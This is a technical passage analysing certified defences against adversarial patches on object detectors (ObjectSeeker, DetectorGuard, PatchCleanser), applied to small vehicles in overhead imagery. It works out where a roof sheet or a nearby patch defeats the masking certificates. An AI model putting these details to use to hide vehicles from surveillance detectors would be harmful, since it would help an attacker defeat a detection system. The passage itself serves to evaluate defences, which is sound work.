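The guaranteed IoA exceeds τ times the masked box's area, minus the box's area outside the object, all divided by the object's area.

If no base box deletes M, then M covers (|M| − |M \ G|) / |G| of the object, which is at least the bound because τ is at most 1. If ObjectSeeker then merges M with other boxes, the union contains all of M, so it covers at least as much of the object as M did, even if the attacker added some of those boxes. In every case the output contains a box with the right label that covers a fraction of the object at least as large as the bound. The certificate holds if the bound is greater than the threshold T.

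For a car of 15 by 6 pixels, |G| is 90. Suppose the detector finds the car in a masked copy and returns a box of 60 pixels, all inside the car. With τ = 0.6, the bound is 0.6 × 60 / 90 = 0.40. If the masked box is kept, it covers 67% of the car. If the attacker replaces it with a base box, that box still covers more than 40%.

Suppose the masked box has 48 pixels, 12 of them outside the car. The bound is (0.6 × 48 − 12) / 90 = 16.8 / 90, or about 0.19. The masked box covers 40% of the car, so the possibility of deletion cuts the guarantee by more than half.

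A higher τ would strengthen both guarantees, to 0.53 and 0.29 at τ = 0.8. But ObjectSeeker would then delete fewer duplicates, and in clean images the extra boxes would count as false detections. In the experiments, lowering τ improved average precision and reduced certified recall.

### The cost of a one-pixel error

If a masked box has a pixels inside the object and s pixels outside it, the bound at τ = 0.6 becomes

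(0.6 a − 0.4 s) / |G|

Each pixel inside the object adds 0.6 to the numerator, and each pixel outside it subtracts 0.4. When the object is small, even a slightly loose box has a lot of its area outside the object.

The table gives the bound for a masked box that is too large by the same number of pixels on each side. In the first two columns of results, the whole car is visible, as it might be when the patch is far from it. In the last two, only the third of the car at one end is visible, and the box extends over the hidden part on one side and over the ground on the other three.

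| Box too large on each side by | 15 × 6 car, all visible | 90 × 36 car, all visible | 15 × 6 car, a third visible | 90 × 36 car, a third visible |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 pixels | 0.60 | 0.60 | 0.20 | 0.20 |
| 1 pixel | 0.40 | 0.57 | 0.15 | 0.19 |
| 2 pixels | 0.16 | 0.54 | 0.07 | 0.19 |
| 3 pixels | none | 0.50 | none | 0.18 |

A one-pixel error removes a third of the small car's guarantee and about 5% of the large car's. A two-pixel error removes nearly three quarters of the small car's guarantee. At three pixels, the small car's bound is negative, so it has no guarantee, even though the masked box covers the whole car.

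The comparison overstates the difference if the detector's errors shrink with the size of the object, as they probably do to some extent. But the certificate is measured against the annotated box, so annotation errors count in the same way as detector errors. If an annotator draws the box around a 15 by 6 pixel car one pixel too tight on every side, the box is only 13 by 4 pixels, and a detector that found the car's true outline would have 38 of its 90 pixels outside the annotated box.

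### What a threshold of zero allows

The main ObjectSeeker experiments set the threshold T to 0, so a single shared pixel is enough. The bound must still be greater than zero, so at τ = 0.6 less than 60% of the masked box can lie outside the object. A masked box of 18 by 12 pixels around the whole 15 by 6 car just passes. Its area is 2.4 times the car's, and the bound is 0.04, or fewer than four pixels.

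Xiang and colleagues also measured certified recall at higher thresholds, using YOLOR on VOC. Averaged over the thresholds, it was 34.5% for far-patches, 25.7% for close-patches and 4.35% for over-patches, compared with 58.9%, 46.7% and 18.0% at T = 0. Part of the drop occurs because the bound can never exceed τ, so ObjectSeeker can't certify anything at a threshold of 0.6 or more, and those zeros lower all three averages. Dividing by 0.6 gives a rough average of 57%, 43% and 7% over the thresholds where a certificate is possible. So requiring a box to cover more of the object lowers certified recall very little when the patch is far away, but it removes more than half of the certificates against a patch on the object.

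Because IoA doesn't measure how far a box extends beyond the object, an attacker could in principle make the detector produce one base box labelled "car" that covers the whole image. That box would delete the masked boxes of every car beneath it, and each car would still have an IoA of 1. Xiang and colleagues acknowledge that a box covering the whole image satisfies their definition, but argue that a defence can't output such boxes all the time because its precision on clean images would collapse. They also built a variant that certifies IoU, but only against far-patches.

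They suggest that T = 0 may be good enough for counting objects or reading traffic signs, but this seems too optimistic for parked cars. If ten parked cars have certificates and the attacker's box covers all ten, the guarantee holds for every car, but the output may contain only one box.

### DetectorGuard and its alerts

ObjectSeeker replaced *DetectorGuard*, an earlier certified defence from the same group. Xiang and Mittal (2021) describe DetectorGuard as the first provable defence for object detectors against patch hiding attacks. It runs an ordinary detector alongside a second network that is less accurate but much harder for a patch to corrupt, and raises an alert if the second network finds an object that the detector has missed.

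The second network is hard to corrupt because it has a small receptive field. In the network that Xiang and Mittal used, BagNet-33, each feature depends on a square of only 33 by 33 pixels. If p is the width of the patch, f the width of this square and s the distance between neighbouring squares, a patch can affect at most

⌈(p + f − 1) / s⌉

features along each axis, where the brackets mean rounding up. Their test used a patch of 32 by 32 pixels and an image of 416 by 416 pixels, from which BagNet-33 produces a grid of 48 by 48 features with squares 8 pixels apart. The patch can therefore affect at most 8 by 8 features, or 64 out of 2,304.

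DetectorGuard moves a window of 8 by 8 features over this grid. At each position, it replaces negative values with zero, then adds up the evidence for each kind of object. An attacker who wants to hide an object can reduce the evidence from the corrupted features to zero, but can't use those features to cancel evidence from the others. DetectorGuard then maps the places where the remaining evidence for an object is strong.

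The defence then compares this map with the ordinary detector's boxes. DetectorGuard normally outputs every box, even one with no marked area beneath it, on the assumption that the weaker network has missed a real object there. If a large cluster of marks has no box over it, DetectorGuard raises an alert instead of outputting any boxes for the image.

To certify an object, the procedure first checks that the defence detects it in the clean image. Then, for each patch position, it sets the evidence from every feature the patch could touch to zero and checks whether a large cluster of marks remains inside the object's box. If a cluster remains for every position, then under attack either the detector outputs a box that covers part of the object, or the cluster has no box over it and the alert goes off.

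In practice, this guarantee is weaker than ObjectSeeker's, because an alert doesn't tell the operator where the hidden object is or what it is. An attacker can also force the system to raise alerts constantly so that it never gives an answer, as the 2023 survey by Xiang and colleagues notes for defences of this kind. Xiang and Mittal consider alerts useful for a self-driving car, which can hand control back to the driver. An analyst with thousands of satellite images could check the flagged ones by eye, but an attacker who can easily trigger alerts could make that a lot of work.

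The ObjectSeeker paper points out that an alert-based defence could meet the same formal standard as ObjectSeeker by replacing each alert with a box over the whole image for every class, since each object would then have an IoA of 1. ObjectSeeker's advantage is that its boxes under attack are usually more informative.

### Certified recall on ground-level photographs

Xiang and Mittal tested DetectorGuard on 500 images from each of three datasets. With YOLOv4 as its ordinary detector, certified recall on COCO was 10.1% for far-patches, 6.5% for close-patches and 1.9% for over-patches. On VOC it was 24.6%, 18.6% and 7.5%. Replacing YOLOv4 with a hypothetical detector that made no mistakes on clean images raised the COCO figures only to 11.5%, 7.0% and 2.2%, so the second network was the main limit on certified recall.

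For the comparison with ObjectSeeker, Xiang and colleagues reran DetectorGuard with two newer detectors, the one-stage YOLOR and a two-stage detector built on a Swin Transformer. They also used a larger patch, a square covering 1% of the image instead of 0.6%. Some of the new figures are higher despite the larger patch, so the two tests clearly differ in other ways, and only the new figures belong in the comparison. The third dataset, KITTI, contains images from a car's cameras with labels for cars, pedestrians and cyclists.

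The table gives certified recall in percent at T = 0, in the order far-patch, close-patch, over-patch. Clean recall is 80% for VOC and KITTI and 60% for COCO. The last column gives average precision on clean images, without a defence and with ObjectSeeker.

| Dataset and detector | ObjectSeeker | DetectorGuard | Clean AP, undefended → ObjectSeeker |
|---|---|---|---|
| VOC, YOLOR | 58.9 / 46.7 / 18.0 | 32.7 / 25.1 / 12.0 | 94.3 → 92.9 |
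| VOC, Swin | 68.0 / 55.2 / 22.5 | 31.2 / 23.0 / 10.4 | 93.9 → 92.6 |
| COCO, YOLOR | 41.5 / 28.8 / 15.5 | 13.7 / 8.0 / 3.0 | 70.3 → 69.3 |
| COCO, Swin | 34.9 / 24.8 / 11.7 | 11.4 / 6.8 / 2.4 | 69.6 → 68.9 |
| KITTI, YOLOR | 82.3 / 48.9 / 10.3 | 24.2 / 8.3 / 0.7 | 93.2 → 92.9 |
| KITTI, Swin | 68.8 / 43.7 / 10.5 | 23.9 / 8.3 / 0.7 | 89.5 → 89.4 |

ObjectSeeker's figures in the table include certification of the class label, which DetectorGuard can't certify. When Xiang and colleagues dropped that requirement, ObjectSeeker's figures for YOLOR on COCO rose to 44.6%, 31.8% and 18.1%. Requiring the label lowers the figures by about three points because detectors tend to confuse similar classes, such as cars and buses, when part of the object is blank.

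Both defences slightly reduce accuracy on clean images. ObjectSeeker lost about one point of average precision on COCO with YOLOR and at most 1.4 points elsewhere. DetectorGuard lost about as much, but unlike ObjectSeeker, which has no alerts, it also raised false alerts on 2.4% of the clean COCO images and 5.2% of the clean VOC images.

Of the three datasets, KITTI is the closest to the problem of protecting vehicles, and it shows the largest gap between a distant patch and one on the object. With YOLOR, certified recall is 82.3% against far-patches but only 10.3% against over-patches. The far-patch figure can exceed the clean recall of 80% because clean recall requires an IoU above 0.5, while the certificate at T = 0 accepts any overlap. On COCO, nearly half of the objects are smaller than the patch, so an over-patch can hide them entirely.

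Against patches on the object, the best result in the table is 22.5%, and the other five are below 20%. Xiang and colleagues describe their absolute results for these patches as limited. All three datasets consist of ground-level images, so none of these figures can be used to estimate performance on vehicles seen from above.

The shape of the patch mattered less than its position. Xiang and colleagues tried rectangles covering 1% of the image with side ratios from 16:1 to 1:16, again with YOLOR on VOC. Certified recall was 58.8% or 58.9% against far-patches and between 16.8% and 21.3% against over-patches. When the patch size rose from 1% to 10% of the image, the far-patch and close-patch results changed little, but the over-patch results fell steadily.

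A certificate for one rectangle also covers every shape that fits inside it, which is useful for overhead images because a sheet can lie at any angle. The 1.2 by 0.84 m sheet from the earlier example has a diagonal of 1.46 m, so a certificate against a square with sides of that length, enlarged to whole pixels, covers the sheet at every angle. The drawback is that the square has more than twice the area of the sheet.

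### Computing time

With k = 30, ObjectSeeker runs the detector 121 times per image. DetectorGuard runs only the ordinary detector and the second network, which take about the same time. On two processors, DetectorGuard took 54.2 milliseconds per VOC image with YOLOv4, compared with 54.0 for YOLOv4 alone. On one processor, it takes roughly twice as long as the detector alone.

ObjectSeeker can use fewer lines to reduce computation, but DetectorGuard certified more objects in the VOC test when the compute budget was below about 20 times that of the undefended detector. Above that, ObjectSeeker certified more. Using more than 30 lines in each direction raised ObjectSeeker's certified recall very little.

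The masked copies don't depend on one another, so several processors can process them at the same time. With k = 10 and images 1280 pixels wide, eight processors cut the time per image from 771 to 117 milliseconds. Shrinking the images to 640 pixels cut it to 40 milliseconds, or 25 images a second, and lowered certified recall only from 58.8% to 58.4%. At 320 pixels, certified recall dropped to 41.2%.

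This last saving would be risky for overhead images. Halving the image's width and height shrinks a 15 by 6 pixel car to 7.5 by 3 pixels, while most objects in VOC photographs are large enough to still be detectable. However, an operator who analyses satellite scenes some time after capture doesn't need to process 25 images a second. Xiang and colleagues similarly suggest that operators could process security video offline.

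### Measured results under a known attack

A certified defence doesn't necessarily perform best against a particular patch. In *Revisiting Adversarial Patch Defenses on Object Detectors*, Zheng, Sun and colleagues (2025) compared 11 defences, nine of them heuristic. They attacked pedestrian detectors with patches from the published T-SEA attack and measured average precision on people. With one patch per image, YOLOv3 scored 32.2% without a defence, 68.5% with the certified defence DetectorGuard and 69.2% with ObjectSeeker, which is also certified. The best heuristic defence, NutNet, reached 87.4%. On Faster R-CNN, NutNet reached 86.1% and ObjectSeeker 71.5%.

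These are measured scores, and they require an IoU of at least 0.5 with the annotated person. ObjectSeeker may well lose points for boxes that cover only part of a person, even though its certificate would accept them. The two certified defences also scored within a point of each other on both detectors, although ObjectSeeker's certified recall is several times higher on COCO. The test is therefore weak evidence of which defence offers the stronger guarantee.

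The heuristic defences' scores also depend on the attacker not adapting to the defence. Zheng and colleagues bypassed several of these defences using patches designed with the defence in mind. SAC was easy to bypass, but PAD held up fairly well.

Zheng and colleagues write that ObjectSeeker requires explicit limits on the number and size of the patches. The certificate does, but the deployed defence needs only a limit on their number, because its masks don't change with patch size.

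### Certificates published since ObjectSeeker

The 2023 survey by Xiang and colleagues covers 17 certified defences against patches. Only two of them, DetectorGuard and ObjectSeeker, are for object detection, while one protects a segmentation model and the rest protect image classifiers. Two years later, DetectorGuard and ObjectSeeker were still the only certified defences in the benchmark by Zheng and colleagues.

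More recent certificates are mostly for tasks easier than object detection. *PatchDEMUX* (Jacob et al., 2025) certifies a classifier that lists all the kinds of object in an image, and tests it on COCO and VOC. It treats each kind as a separate yes-or-no question and protects each answer with an existing certified classifier that also uses masking. This could guarantee the answer that a scene contains a car, but not where the car is or how many there are.

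*Toward Patch Robustness Certification and Detection for Deep Learning Systems* (Zhou, Wei and colleagues, 2025) also uses masking. The "detection" in its title means noticing that an image contains an attack, not finding objects. For the images it certifies, the paper's method, HiCert, guarantees a warning on harmful patched versions. These include some images that earlier methods couldn't certify because the classifier gave the wrong label or different labels to different masked copies. HiCert certifies labels and doesn't return boxes.

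ObjectSeeker's results from 2022 therefore appear to be the best published certified recall for object detectors as of late 2026. For a single patch covering 1% of the image, its highest figures on COCO are 41.5% for far-patches, 28.8% for close-patches and 15.5% for over-patches, all using YOLOR with the class label included and T = 0. Neither the survey nor the benchmark is presented as exhaustive, and both predate 2026, so a better certificate may exist.

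## Why a small target can lose the guarantee

A masking certificate depends on some masked copy removing the whole patch while leaving enough of the object for the detector to recognise. If the target is small, the patch may hide most of it, and then no choice of masks can help. Even if the patch hides only a little of the target, every mask that removes the patch may also blank the rest of the target. More closely spaced masks can fix this second problem, but they take more computing time.

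### Patches sized by the frame

The main ObjectSeeker experiments use a square patch covering 1% of the image. On a frame of 1024 by 1024 pixels, that patch has 116 times the area of the 15 by 6 pixel car in the 0.30 m image and 3.2 times that of the 90 by 36 pixel car in the 0.05 m image. It can hide either car, so certified recall for these cars against on-target patches of this size is zero. This result does not establish whether the cars can be certified against a smaller patch, such as one printed on a sheet of A0 paper.

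Some objects in the published tests have the same problem. Xiang and colleagues report that 47.2% of the objects in their COCO test images, and 9.7% of those in VOC, occupy less than 1% of the image. These percentages only approximate the share of objects that the patch can hide completely, because a square patch can't cover every object with a smaller area. A 200-by-40-pixel object has fewer pixels than the patch, but nearly half of it would still show.

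Complete hiding explains only part of the low results against on-target patches, because most objects too large to hide completely also lose the guarantee. With the YOLOR detector, ObjectSeeker certifies 15.5% of COCO objects against these patches. Even if all of them are among the 52.8% of objects larger than the patch, only 29% of the larger objects have a certificate. On VOC, nine objects in ten are larger than the patch and certified recall is 18.0%, so at most 20% of the larger objects have a certificate.

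Xiang and colleagues also grouped the VOC objects by size, in steps of 5% of the image. Larger objects were more likely to have a certificate, and size mattered most for on-target patches. On a 1024-pixel frame, the lowest group would include everything up to a square 229 pixels wide. Both example cars would fall into that group, and the larger one has only a sixteenth of the group's maximum area. The breakdown is too coarse to show how certified recall changes among objects the size of vehicles seen from above.

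### Patches sized by the target or in metres

A patch limit set as a share of the target avoids these unrealistic sizes. The roof sheet covers 12% of the car at any resolution, and the aerial attack papers usually size their patches this way. The sheet would fill 1% of a frame only if the frame were 10 m across on the ground, or about 33 pixels at 0.30 m per pixel.

However, a limit set as a share of the target's area allows a larger patch on a larger vehicle. A 12% limit permits about 1 square metre on the example car and 3.6 square metres on a bus 12 m long and 2.5 m wide. This is useful for comparing detectors across object sizes, but an attacker with one sheet of paper has the same size of patch for either vehicle.

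A limit in metres describes that attacker better. The vehicle also limits the decal's size. Shrestha and colleagues require the decal to fit on one flat panel without overhanging, so it can't bridge the gap between a truck's cab and its cargo bed.

Under such a limit, the roof sheet leaves at least 78% of the car untouched in both example images. The masks then determine whether the car can keep its certificate.

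### Mask lines that miss the car

With k mask lines per axis, the distance between neighbouring lines in ObjectSeeker is

s = ⌈W / (k + 1)⌉

where W is the width of the frame in pixels. For W = 1024 and the default k = 30, s is 34 pixels. A 15 by 6 pixel car can lie entirely between two neighbouring vertical lines and also between two neighbouring horizontal ones.

Suppose that no line crosses the car and that the patch covers at least one pixel of it. Each line then has the whole car on one side, and a mask that removes the patch must blank that side. However small the patch is, the mask removes the car too, so the detector can't find the car.

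Xiang and colleagues do not calculate how often this happens, but it follows from their spacing rule. If a car of w by h pixels is aligned with the image axes and lies at a random position, the probability that no line crosses it is

(1 − w/s) × (1 − h/s)

as long as w and h are both smaller than s. For the 15 by 6 pixel car, this is (1 − 15/34) × (1 − 6/34), or 46%. If the car's edges always fall exactly on pixel boundaries, a line that runs along an edge no longer counts as crossing the car, and the figure rises to 50%. A car parked at 45 degrees has a larger upright box, about 15 by 15 pixels, which the lines miss 31% of the time.

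The other cars can't be certified either. Each car is smaller than the spacing between lines, so at most one vertical and one horizontal line can cross it. An attacker who puts the sheet across the vertical line defeats both of that line's masks, because each leaves part of the sheet visible. If a horizontal line also crosses the car, the attacker can put the sheet over the point where the two lines meet. A patch of two by two pixels can do this, so no 15 by 6 pixel car can have a certificate against a roof sheet in an arbitrary position. ObjectSeeker's certified recall for these cars would be zero with the default settings.

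The certificate has to cover the worst position, even one an attacker could hit only by luck. An attacker would rarely know where the lines will fall, since that depends on how the operator crops the image. A narrower threat model would keep the guarantee for some cars. If the sheet always lies in the middle of the roof, a line crosses the car beside the sheet in about a third of cases. The part still visible is then a strip at most five pixels long, or a single row.

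### The same car at four resolutions

A roof sheet narrower than the line spacing can block only one vertical line, so the defender needs two lines across every car. The spacing on the ground must therefore be no more than half the car's length. With k = 30, the spacing is about 3.3% of the frame's width, so a 4.5 m car is certain to have two lines across it only if the frame is less than about 68 m wide on the ground. If the frame is wider than about 135 m, a car of that length never has two.

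The table applies this to a 1024-pixel frame with k = 30. The last column gives the longest strip of the car still visible under at least one mask when the attacker puts the sheet in the worst position. The values are ranges because they depend on where the lines fall on the car.

| Ground sample distance | Ground width of the frame | Car, in pixels | Vertical lines across the car | Strip still visible |
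|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 m | 51 m | 90 × 36 | 2 or 3 | 11 to 28 of 90 columns |
| 0.10 m | 102 m | 45 × 18 | 1 or 2 | none for about 70% of cars, otherwise at most 5 of 45 |
| 0.15 m | 154 m | 30 × 12 | 0 or 1 | none |
| 0.30 m | 307 m | 15 × 6 | 0 or 1 | none |

At 0.05 m per pixel, a strip of every car stays visible, but it covers only 12% to 31% of the car. The horizontal lines add almost nothing because the car is only 36 pixels wide and the attacker can place the sheet over the one line that usually crosses it.

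Enlarging the image wouldn't change any of this. If the operator scales the 0.30 m frame up to 3072 pixels, the car grows to 45 by 18 pixels, but the line spacing also triples. Only the car's size relative to the frame matters, which is one reason to cut a scene into smaller tiles.

### Adding more lines

The defender can also keep the frame and draw more lines. With 200 lines per axis, the lines are 6 pixels apart, and at least two cross the length of every 15 by 6 pixel car. This requires 800 masked copies instead of 120.

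| Lines per axis | Masked copies | Spacing, in pixels | Strip visible at 0.30 m | Strip visible at 0.05 m |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | 120 | 34 | none | 11 to 28 of 90 columns |
| 100 | 400 | 11 | 0 to 2 of 15 columns | 23 to 28 |
| 200 | 800 | 6 | 2 to 4 | 30 to 33 |
| 1,023 | 4,092 | 1 | 5 | 33 |

The last row has a line between every pair of neighbouring pixels, so it shows the most that ObjectSeeker's masks could leave visible. A sheet in the middle of the roof touches 5 of the car's 15 columns, with 5 on either side. Each mask blanks everything on one side of a line, so a mask that hides the whole sheet also hides one end of the car, and the detector would have to find the car from the remaining 5 by 6 pixels.

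The ObjectSeeker paper found almost no gain from using more than 30 lines, which seems to conflict with these figures, but its experiment doesn't test a case like the roof sheet. Xiang and colleagues also compared several values of k for on-target patches covering 1% to 100% of the image, and the results were very similar. Their smallest patch is a tenth of the width of a square frame, or about three line spacings, and most VOC objects are larger than that, so finer spacing adds little. At 0.30 m per pixel, the roof sheet is less than a sixth of a line spacing wide.

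More copies also produce more stray boxes for ObjectSeeker to remove. In the VOC test, raising k lowered average precision on clean images by less than half a point. The loss could be larger for 800 copies of a scene with hundreds of small cars.

A defender who fixes the patch size in advance can use much smaller masks. Xiang and colleagues note that their method works with any set of masks as long as at least one removes every pixel the attacker controls. A blank rectangle of 5 by 4 pixels would remove the roof sheet and leave 78% of the small car visible, compared with a third for the best one-sided mask. But using a separate mask for each possible position would take about a million detector runs per frame. Rectangles of 10 by 9 pixels, placed every 6 pixels in each direction, would reduce the number of runs to about 29,000, but a single rectangle could then hide two thirds of the car.

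### Patches away from the car

Small cars can keep a guarantee against distant patches. If at least 33 columns or 33 rows of pixels separate the patch from the car, some line falls between them, and one of that line's masks removes the patch and leaves the whole car visible. This 33-pixel distance is the same for cars of any size, and equals about 10 m on the ground at 0.30 m per pixel and 1.7 m at 0.05 m per pixel.

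The far-patch category in the ObjectSeeker paper is stricter than this because its margin is 102 pixels on both axes. At that distance, at least three lines separate the patch from the car. The detector still has to find the car next to a large blank area, meet the higher confidence threshold for masked boxes, and draw a fairly tight box around it.

Patches closer than 10 m to the car are a problem in the coarse image. If the sheet lies on the ground 1 m beyond the car's bumper, in line with the car, then in nearly half of cases no vertical line falls on the car or in the gap, so every vertical mask that removes the sheet also removes the car. Horizontal masks can leave at most a row or two of the car visible. At 0.05 m per pixel, the defender can always remove the same sheet while losing at most 13 of the car's 90 columns. The three ground strips that Woo and Lee tested lay right beside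 the car, well inside the 10 m limit.

An owner who wants to hide a car can reach its roof and the ground around it, so a guarantee that only covers patches at least 10 m away leaves out the easiest places to put one. Distant patches are still a threat in principle. Xiang and colleagues cite DPatch, an early attack on object detectors that worked with a patch in the corner of the image covering less than 0.5% of the pixels. But in a frame with 0.30 m pixels, a patch covering 0.5% of the image would be 22 m wide on the ground.

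Against far-patches, Xiang and colleagues could also certify box quality in terms of IoU, which matters more than mere overlap for counting parked cars. With YOLOR and a required IoU of 0.5, certified recall was 48.3% on VOC and 37.8% on COCO. Let B be the area that the masked box shares with the annotated box, A the part of the annotated box it misses and C the part of the masked box outside the annotated box. The guaranteed IoU is

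(τB − (1 − τ)C) / (A + B + C)

with τ = 0.8 in their tests. If the masked box is one pixel too large on each side, the guarantee is 0.73 for the 90 by 36 pixel car and 0.46 for the 15 by 6 pixel one. The small car fails the test because of a one-pixel error, even though the patch is far away and the whole car is visible.

### Recognising a car from a strip

Even when part of the car stays visible, the certificate holds only if the detector recognises the car from that part. The published measurements for partly hidden vehicles in overhead images are indirect, and most come from larger targets.

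The most relevant figures are for Shrestha and colleagues' control decal, which hid few vehicles from any of the four detectors. But the test included only vehicles with at least 900 visible pixels, ten times the area of the 15 by 6 pixel car, and a decal covers much less than a one-sided mask does. Woo and Lee's random roof sheet reduced detection far more than the decal did.

Evaluations rarely include such cases, as the labelling rules in Shrestha and colleagues' dataset show. They marked a vehicle as "ignored" if fewer than 150 of its pixels, or less than a quarter of its full outline, were visible. They ignored 3,452 of the 21,767 annotated vehicles under these rules. A strip of 5 by 6 pixels would also be ignored, and most of the strips in the 0.05 m image would fall below the one-quarter limit.

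Drone images contain many vehicles that other objects partly hide. *OGMN* (Li, Diao and colleagues, 2023) reports about ten times as many overlaps between objects in the drone dataset VisDrone as in CityPersons, a dataset of pedestrians photographed at street level. It attributes this to the changing height and angle of drones, and notes that the overlaps cluster in a few crowded parts of each image. Overlap often hides an object's most recognisable features.

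Their detector estimates where objects overlap, crops those areas and examines them a second time. It reached a mean average precision of 35.0% on VisDrone, 5.3 points more than the baseline. The gain suggests that overlap somewhat reduces the accuracy of ordinary detectors. But the score averages over all objects, so it doesn't measure how often the detector finds a vehicle with two thirds of its area hidden. Satellite images provide even less evidence, since the camera looks almost straight down and cars seldom hide one another. Detectors trained only on such images have probably been trained on few partly hidden cars.

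In a more controlled test, *The Impact of Partial Occlusion on Pedestrian Detectability* (2022) ran seven detectors on pedestrians who were 0% to 99% hidden. The detectors performed worse as more of the pedestrian was hidden, and one-stage detectors especially tended to become less confident. The exact rates don't transfer to cars seen from above, but lower confidence is a problem for ObjectSeeker because it applies a strict confidence threshold to masked boxes.

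Operators often lower the confidence threshold to find more small objects, but this raises certified recall only up to a point. On COCO, certified recall stopped rising once clean recall passed 70%, which Xiang and colleagues attribute to the threshold for masked boxes having reached its fixed minimum. Small vehicles that the detector finds only at low confidence would therefore add to clean recall but not to certified recall. The defender could also lower that minimum, but this would produce more false boxes.

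Nikouei and colleagues explain that small objects are also harder to recognize because detectors shrink the image as they process it, which removes the edges and textures that identify them. In many detectors, the finest internal grid has one cell for every 8 by 8 block of pixels, so a 5 by 6 pixel strip is smaller than a single cell. The strip has the same 30-pixel area as a whole car photographed at about 0.52 m per pixel, but it lacks the car's outline.

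Training detectors on masked images might help. Xiang and colleagues used detectors without special training, so their results do not show how well a detector could learn to recognise cars from strips. Training examples would be easy to make, because the operator can apply the masks to any annotated image. But training couldn't help with a car that the masks cover completely.

### Certificates tested on overhead images

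A search of preprints in October 2026 found no patch certificate evaluated on overhead images such as those in DOTA, VisDrone, xView or COWC. The search did not cover the wider web, so such a result may exist. The newest masking certificate it found, *MRCert* (2026), covers inputs that an attacker has already patched, but like HiCert it certifies labels instead of bounding boxes.

An earlier certificate for object detectors also suggests that low certified scores can understate robustness. *Detection as Regression* (2020) covers small changes spread over the whole image, not patches. It smooths a detector by running it on many noisy copies of the image and taking the median of the results. With YOLOv3, average precision was 48.66% for the ordinary detector, 31.93% for the smoothed one, and 4.21% with a certificate. With two other detectors, the certified figure was below 2%. Yet when the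 researchers attacked their most robust smoothed detector, its recall dropped by only 1.1%, and they concluded that their bound was probably quite loose.

A car without an ObjectSeeker certificate may likewise still be detected under a real attack. ObjectSeeker keeps the boxes that the ordinary detector finds in the original image, so if a roof sheet fails to fool that detector, the car stays in the output even if every mask that covers the sheet also blanks the car. How often this happens depends on the strength of the attack, which is limited at 0.30 m per pixel because the camera captures so little of the pattern.

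## Certificates for classifying a single cropped target

Many systems for overhead images first detect possible targets, then cut a small crop around each one and pass it to a classifier, which gives the whole crop one label, such as "car", "van" or "background". A car fills much more of a crop than of a 1024-pixel frame, which removes the main reason ObjectSeeker's half-image masks fail on small vehicles. Researchers have also published far more certificates for classifiers than for detectors.

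A classifier's certificate protects only the label. If a roof sheet makes the detector miss the car, the system never makes a crop and the classifier never runs. The proof also assumes that the attacked crop and the clean one differ only inside the patch. An attacker who shifts the detector's box by a few pixels changes nearly every pixel of the crop, so the proof no longer applies. The guarantee holds only if the crop's position doesn't depend on the attacked image, for example if the operator always crops the same parking bays or works through a regular grid.

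For example, a crop of 64 by 64 pixels at 0.10 m per pixel covers 6.4 m of ground in each direction. The 4.5 m car measures 45 by 18 pixels and lies horizontally in the middle, in columns 9 to 53 and rows 23 to 40, counting from 0. A patch 12 pixels square is just large enough for the 1.2 m roof sheet. The patch covers 3.5% of the crop and 18% of the car.

### Two rounds of masking

*PatchCleanser* (Xiang, Mahloujifar and Mittal, 2021) shows how to certify an image classifier of any architecture by blanking parts of the image twice. The defender chooses a set of masks so that at least one covers the whole patch, wherever it lies. The classifier then labels one copy of the image per mask. If all the copies get the same label, the defence returns it.

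If the labels differ, the defence checks the copies that disagree with the most common label, one at a time. It blanks a second region of the copy with each mask in the set in turn. If all the twice-masked versions get the same label, the defence returns that label. Otherwise it moves on to the next copy. If no copy passes this test, it returns the most common label from the first round.

Suppose the defence uses nine masks, and an adversarial patch on a sheet on the car's roof makes the classifier label the crop "background". Eight of the masked copies still show part of the patch and also get the label "background", while the ninth hides it completely and gets "car". The defence then adds a second mask to the ninth copy, trying each mask in turn. Because the patch is already hidden, the second mask only covers a little more of the clean image. If the classifier labels all of these copies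 "car", the defence returns "car".

The second round is necessary because the attacker can also create odd labels. A patch might make the classifier label one of the eight other copies "truck". But that copy still contains part of the patch, and one of the second masks will remove it. The label then changes back to "car", so the defence discards the copy.

The certificate requires the classifier F to give the true label y on the clean image under every pair of masks:

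F(x ⊙ m₀ ⊙ m₁) = y for all m₀ and m₁ in the mask set

The pairs include each mask combined with itself, so the condition also covers single masks. If a crop passes this test and an attacker then adds a patch, the first round can't produce a wrong label by unanimous agreement, because one mask removes the patch and that copy gets the true label. A copy with a wrong label can't pass the second round either, because one of the second masks removes the patch and breaks the agreement.

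The remaining case is the default answer, the most common label. If that label were wrong, the copy without the patch would have disagreed with it. All of that copy's twice-masked versions got the true label, so the defence would have returned the true label in the second round. The defence therefore returns the true label whatever the patch contains.

### Mask size on a 64-pixel crop

The defender has to estimate the patch size in advance. Let n be the width of the crop, p the width of the patch and k the number of mask positions along each axis. Xiang and colleagues set the distance s between neighbouring positions and the mask width w to

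s = ⌈(n − p + 1) / k⌉

w = p + s − 1

The second formula ensures that no patch is missed between neighboring masks. A patch that extends just past the right edge of one mask starts w − p + 1 columns after that mask does. The next mask starts s columns after the first, so it covers the patch if s is no larger than w − p + 1.

With n = 64, p = 12 and k = 3, the distance is ⌈53 / 3⌉ = 18 pixels and each mask is 29 pixels wide. The masks start at columns 0, 18 and 35, with the last shifted left by one pixel to end at the edge of the crop. The same three positions apply vertically, giving nine masks of 29 by 29 pixels.

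The middle row of masks covers the full width of the car. The left and right masks in that row together cover columns 0 to 28 and 35 to 63, leaving 6 of the car's 45 columns visible, or 13% of its area. To certify the crop, the classifier must recognise a car from a strip 0.6 m long across the middle of the roof. That is still better than ObjectSeeker's default masks, which can completely hide about 70% of cars in a 1024-pixel frame at this resolution.

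Small changes in the conditions can shrink the strip or remove it. A 12-pixel sheet that isn't aligned with the pixel grid touches 13 columns, which requires 30-pixel masks and leaves 4 columns in view. To cover a 12-pixel square turned to any angle, the defender has to allow for a patch at least 17 pixels wide. This requires masks at least 32 pixels wide, and two of them can cover the crop from end to end. Even with the original 12-pixel patch, two overlapping masks can hide the whole car if the crop is about eight pixels off centre.

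More mask positions allow smaller masks but increase the number of mask pairs to check. The table shows the smallest share of the car that any pair of masks leaves visible, assuming a centred car and a 12-pixel patch.

| Positions per axis | Masks | Mask width, in pixels | Least of the car in view | Pairs to check |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 9 | 29 | 13% | 45 |
| 5 | 25 | 22 | 4% | 325 |
| 6 | 36 | 20 | 30% | 666 |
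| 9 | 81 | 17 | 29% | 3,321 |
| 14 | 196 | 15 | 44% | 19,306 |
| 53 | 2,809 | 12 | 64% | 3,946,645 |

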